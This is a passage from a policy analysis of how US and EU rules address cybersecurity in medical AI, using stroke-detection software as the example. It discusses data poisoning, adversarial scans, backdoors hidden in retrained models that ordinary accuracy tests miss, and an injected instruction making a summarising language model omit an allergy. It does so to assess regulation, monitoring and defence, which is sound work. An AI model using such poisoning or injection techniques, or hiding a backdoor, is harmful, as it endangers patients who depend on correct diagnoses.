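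The January 2025 draft describes how an attacker could poison training data, craft inputs that make a model err (which it calls evasion), copy a model, extract private data from it or exaggerate its biases. It also lists performance drift as something an attacker could cause by changing the data a model receives. A maker following the draft would explain how it had dealt with each threat that applied to its product.

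The draft already affects device makers. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports in *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* that its lawyers have seen a dramatic increase in FDA questions on topics such as data poisoning since the draft and CR515 appeared. Some questions concerned products whose only connection was a USB port.

Europe's rules are more explicit about AI. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, makers must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned data, tampering with pre-trained components, and adversarial inputs. Until August 2028, medical device makers have to meet only the more general requirements of the Medical Device Regulation. They must develop software according to the state of the art, including in information security, and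 protect devices "as far as possible" against unauthorised access that could stop a device from working as intended.

To comply with Article 15, the stroke vendor could record where its training scans came from, check any public model it started with, and test the finished product with altered scans. Those tests should send scans through the real gateway and image processing, because the laboratory attacks mostly skipped those steps.

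The software list required by section 524B helps device makers identify products affected by flaws in shared components. When researchers found flaws in the MONAI toolkit and the Triton server in 2025, a maker with an accurate list could have checked within minutes whether its product used either one. The law requires the maker to give the list to the FDA, and the guidance recommends giving it to hospitals too. But the requirement covers software components, and it's unclear whether downloaded model weights count. A poisoned starting model could therefore be missing from a list that otherwise meets the law.

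### Hazard monitoring

Section 524B requires device makers to have a plan to monitor "cybersecurity vulnerabilities and exploits", but its monitoring duty does not cover accuracy. A maker could meet that duty and track every published flaw in its software without noticing that its stroke model's sensitivity for detecting clots had fallen from 90% to 70%.

The FDA's final guidance also focuses on flaws. It recommends that makers track the percentage of known flaws they have fixed, the time from finding a flaw to releasing a fix, and the time until customers have installed it. These figures would show whether a stroke vendor maintains its product well, although the FDA sets no targets for them.

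Other American rules require makers to handle complaints and analyse data on the quality of their products. These rules depend heavily on someone noticing a problem and complaining, which is unlikely when an alert is missing. The January 2025 draft goes further by asking makers to describe their performance monitoring plan if they rely on monitoring to control a risk.

The European Medical Device Regulation requires makers to actively collect performance data throughout a device's life. They must also report a statistically significant rise in the frequency or severity of less serious incidents if it could affect the device's balance of benefit and risk. To detect such a rise, a vendor of stroke-detection software would have to decide in advance how many missed clots to expect, then count how many the software actually misses. It could, for example, compare a monthly sample of unflagged scans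 with the radiologists' reports and run test scans with known results every night.

None of these rules specifies how small a fall in accuracy the maker must be able to detect. The smaller the fall, the more confirmed cases a monitor needs, and the earlier calculation showed that the difference is large. Two plans could look equally thorough but differ in what they can detect, so a regulator would have to ask how small a fall each would detect and how soon.

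### Malicious-use detection

The FDA recommends that devices detect and record suspected break-ins. Events to record include changes to settings, failed logins and unusual network traffic. The logs should be stored securely away from the device in a format that security software can read, and the maker should tell hospitals how to use them. The device should also alert users to unusual behaviour that might indicate a breach.

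For the stroke system, such a log would record that someone had lowered the length threshold for an alert and which account they used. It probably wouldn't reveal an altered scan from a legitimate gateway, because the connection would look normal. To detect an attacker probing the model, the vendor would also have to define thousands of near-identical scans from one hospital as suspicious.

HIPAA requires hospitals, and vendors that handle identifiable patient data for them, to record and review activity in systems that hold such data. This requirement is binding, unlike the FDA's recommendations on logging, but a hospital can comply without checking for signs that someone has manipulated a model.

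The AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, and makers and hospitals will generally have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. That may be too short. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that poisoning takes 6 to 12 months to detect, and by then the maker could have lost the records of how it began. Keeping full logs for two years would cost more and leave more patient data to protect, so the maker might keep full logs for six months and a reduced version for longer.

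### Safe operation and recovery

Section 524B requires makers to release updates on a "reasonably justified regular cycle". They must also release fixes for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risk "as soon as possible", outside that cycle. A cloud vendor can update its own server once for all its customers, but it may need each hospital's help to update the forwarding software on the hospital's network.

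The FDA also recommends that makers specify how well each part of a system works when it loses its connection to the rest, including during a long outage. Stroke software needs an especially clear specification, because an outage can go unnoticed. The maker could show that the phone displays a warning when the server stops responding and that the gateway alerts the hospital to undelivered scans. The maker should also state what happens to scans that have been waiting for hours.

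For recovery, the guidance recommends that devices let an authorised user restore trusted settings. It also recommends that makers keep the tools and test suites used to build the product, so engineers can check a repair quickly. A stroke vendor could demonstrate both in a drill that follows the reconnection steps described earlier.

The guidance recommends that makers weigh benefit against risk before changing how a device works during a security event, rather than shut it down whenever they suspect an attack. The switch-off rule takes a similar approach. But the FDA considers it impossible to quantify the likelihood of a security incident from past data or modelling, so a hospital using the rule would have to treat its probability of compromise as a rough judgement and check whether other plausible values would change the decision.

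The AI Act is stricter with hospitals. If a hospital has reason to think that a high-risk system presents an unacceptable risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the maker and the authorities. The hospital must also give a suitable person the authority to oversee the system, and the maker must design the system so that this person can stop it safely. Under the Act, the overseer should also be aware of automation bias. The Act doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be before a hospital suspends use.

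HIPAA requires hospitals and contractors that handle identifiable patient data to have backups, a recovery plan and a plan for operating in an emergency. A January 2025 proposal would make these duties much more specific by requiring written procedures for restoring critical systems within 72 hours and requiring contractors to tell the hospital within 24 hours of activating their emergency plans. *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (Higgins and Hafkey, 2026) lists further measures, including yearly penetration tests, vulnerability scans every six months and yearly written proof that contractors use certain safeguards.

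The proposal isn't in force. The government had planned final action for May 2026 but now calls it a long-term action with a target of July 2027. Even the 72-hour limit would do little for a patient who has a stroke during an outage, so the hospital would still need a fallback that works within minutes.

### AI and cloud companies outside device law

The FDA can apply section 524B only to medical devices. Congress excluded from that category some software that supports clinicians' decisions, provided that it doesn't analyse medical images or signals and that clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations. Stroke software analyses images, so it remains a device. A language model that summarises a referral letter may not be a device, although an injected instruction could make it leave out an allergy.

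The exclusion assumes that a clinician who can review a recommendation won't rely on it too heavily. In the experiments, doctors and radiologists often accepted wrong advice even when they had the information they needed to reject it.

American rules on certifying health-record software could cover some of this AI, but the government is easing them. A rule it finalised in October 2026 should save $1.5 billion in compliance costs, although it is less sweeping than the original proposal, according to *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026).

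In Europe, a language model used for diagnosis would generally be a medical device. The AI Act separately classes emergency patient triage systems as high-risk, with duties that apply from 2 December 2027. A general tool for summarising or writing notes might fall into neither category.

Device regulators also don't directly oversee cloud providers, as the MITRE analysis pointed out. They hold the device maker responsible for its suppliers. The FDA's guidance includes cloud infrastructure among the risks a maker should assess, and its quality rules require controls on suppliers. The stroke vendor could meet these expectations by checking the cloud provider's security certificates, requiring incident reports in the contract, and finding out whether it shares graphics cards with other customers. A small vendor may have little power to negotiate such terms with a large cloud company.

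Cloud providers have duties under other laws. HIPAA covers a provider that stores identifiable patient data for a hospital or its vendor. But some products, like Aidoc's software for lung clots, remove identifying details from a scan before uploading it. This protects privacy, but it may put the cloud copy outside HIPAA's security rules, even though changing that copy could still harm the patient. Europe's NIS2 directive, which covers the security of important services, applies to most cloud providers whether or not their data identify anyone.

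### Older devices and retrained models

Section 524B applies when a maker submits a new application. It took effect on 29 March 2023, too late to cover the applications for ContaCT and Viz LVO. *It's the Law Now* (Won and Shapiro, 2023) notes that on 1 October that year, security became part of the checklist for refusing incomplete applications. An older product comes under section 524B only if its maker changes it enough to need a new application, but the FDA can still use its general powers over unsafe devices.

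When a maker applies for a change, the amount of security information to submit depends on the kind of change. The FDA lists new connections and different encryption as changes that may affect security. It suggests a much shorter security file for changes unlikely to affect security, such as an altered algorithm that leaves the software's structure and connections the same.

That makes sense for a small correction to conventional software, but a retrained model can fit the same description. Poisoned scans in the new training data could change the network's behaviour without changing its structure or connections. The FDA would still review evidence of the model's accuracy, but a backdoor doesn't show up on ordinary test images. The agency could close this gap by treating new training data as a change that may affect security.

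The AI Act also exempts most systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly. According to Orrick, systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed significantly. This could include products used in public hospitals that count as public authorities.

### Who has to be told

Suppose a stroke AI vendor discovers that an intruder controlled its server for three weeks and may have suppressed some alerts. The vendor doesn't yet know whether any patient was affected.

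In the United States, the vendor must report to the FDA, normally within 30 days, if it has information reasonably suggesting that its product may have contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to contribute to either if it happened again. A hospital must report deaths and serious injuries linked to a device within 10 working days, but reporting other malfunctions is voluntary. These duties are easiest to apply when someone has identified a faulty result, but the vendor in this example has only a suspicion, and each hospital may be unaware of any problem.

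The FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016) gives makers an incentive to warn customers. If a flaw creates an uncontrolled risk, the maker should tell customers within 30 days and supply a fix within 60. The agency doesn't intend to enforce a separate reporting duty against makers that meet these deadlines and share information through a recognised security group, as long as nobody is known to have been seriously harmed. A warning after 30 days would come far too late for a patient with a missed clot, but it could still help one with a missed lung nodule.

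HIPAA requires that patients affected by a data breach be notified within 60 days, but the notice doesn't have to tell them that a diagnosis may be wrong. Another law, CIRCIA, will require many important organisations to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026) reports that CISA sent the final rule for review on 1 October and that its exact scope is not yet settled.

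In Europe, device makers must report serious incidents to national authorities within 15 days, and sooner after a death. If they take corrective action for safety reasons, they must also warn users. The AI Act has its own reporting duty, but for medical devices it covers only violations of fundamental rights, because the device rules already cover injuries.

None of these rules clearly requires the vendor to give each hospital a list of the scans whose results may be wrong. Radiologists would need that list to decide which patients to check again. A hospital can require it by contract, with a deadline of hours for recent stroke patients and days for everyone else.

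### Should there be a fixed test?

No American or European rule sets a measurable level of attack resistance that medical AI must reach. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness and calls for work on ways to measure it, while section 524B requires "reasonable assurance". A regulator can still reject weak evidence under either law.

Makers have good arguments against a single fixed score. An attack that matters for one product may be nearly impossible against another, and a maker can train its model to pass a published test without improving its resistance to other attacks. The earlier experiments on detectors showed that a defence can fail badly against an attacker who knows about it. If a maker tests 300 altered scans and none changes the model's result, the maker can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of similar attacks would succeed, but this estimate doesn't apply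 to other kinds of attack.

Defences can also make a product less accurate on ordinary scans, as adversarial training did in the skin-lesion experiment. If a strict robustness rule had the same effect on stroke software, the software would miss more clots in everyday use, even if no attack ever happened.

Makers also object to overlapping paperwork. *AI Act deal lands* (2026), from the industry association MedTech Europe, argues that they should meet AI requirements through the existing device rules instead of under two laws at once. The July 2026 changes didn't grant this, though the Commission will be able to limit duplicate duties and must ask for technical standards that cover both laws. A pending reform of the device rules could still give makers much of what they want. Taylor Wessing's *update ai enabled medical devices and ivds confirmed as high risk* explains that the Commission has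 proposed making those rules the main framework for medical AI.

TÜV-Verband, which represents German inspection companies, opposes taking medical devices out of the AI Act. In *Medizinprodukte*, it also warns that the reform favoured by EU governments would mean fewer independent checks. Its members earn money from inspections, but device makers also have a financial interest in avoiding them. Moving the Act's duties into device law would do little harm if the protections against poisoning and adversarial inputs moved with them. But those protections could be lost, because the current device rules mention neither threat.

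Vague rules cause problems for companies too. The proposed HIPAA changes would require encryption and passwords that meet current standards from authoritative sources, but they don't name those sources. In the EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026), makers of health-record software object that they can't tell which recommendations they would have to follow. The same complaint could apply to "appropriate" robustness, and it suggests that some makers might welcome a clear minimum.

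The case for a minimum test is strongest for simple, well-known attacks. Hospitals can't easily compare products when each maker chooses its own test, and a maker may see little commercial benefit in testing for an attack its customers will never notice. Mitra and colleagues found that most makers' public summaries don't describe an adequate security assessment. A common test would at least expose products that fail under attacks researchers have known about since 2018.

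A reasonable compromise would be to require a small set of standard tests and publish the results, without treating a pass as proof of security. For stroke software, the set could include altered scans sent through the complete system, a dropped alert, a changed threshold and a restart from a clean copy. Independent testers could then attack the product for a fixed time in ways the maker didn't know in advance. Regulators could set pass marks for the dropped alert and the changed threshold now, because it is clear that the system should detect both. Altered scans need more research before anyone can choose a sensible pass mark.

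### Whether the rules improve security

No study seems to show whether section 524B or the FDA's guidance has reduced attacks, security flaws or harm to patients. The AI Act's duties for medical devices haven't started, so nobody can measure their effect yet.

The FDA now has stronger powers. It can refuse an incomplete application, and failing to maintain the security processes that section 524B requires is a prohibited act. But it doesn't seem to publish how many applications it has refused over security, or how many products were improved after its questions. The increase in FDA questions that Hogan Lovells describes is some evidence that reviewers pay more attention to AI threats. But the law firm advises device makers and gives no figures, and more questions don't necessarily lead to safer products.

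Before the new law, regulators and makers could already use recalls to fix some known flaws in devices. In 2017 Abbott recalled about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States to update software that an attacker could have exploited. Patients got the update at a clinic and kept their pacemakers. This recall does not show that security rules prevent flaws or help anyone discover silent tampering with an AI result.

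In July 2025 Illumina, which makes DNA-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million, without admitting liability, to settle US government allegations that it had sold systems with security flaws and inadequate security programmes. The government relied on a law against false claims for payment, not on section 524B, and argued that the claims were false even if no one had broken in. The case gives companies that sell to the government a reason to take security seriously, but it didn't concern clinical AI.

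Researchers could learn more about whether section 524B works by comparing similar products whose makers applied shortly before and after 29 March 2023. If it works, the later products should have fewer serious flaws, and their makers should fix those flaws sooner. The FDA already asks makers for their repair times, so publishing averages for each type of device would make part of this comparison possible without naming any company. Repair times don't measure resistance to altered scans, so testing that would still require independent access to the models.
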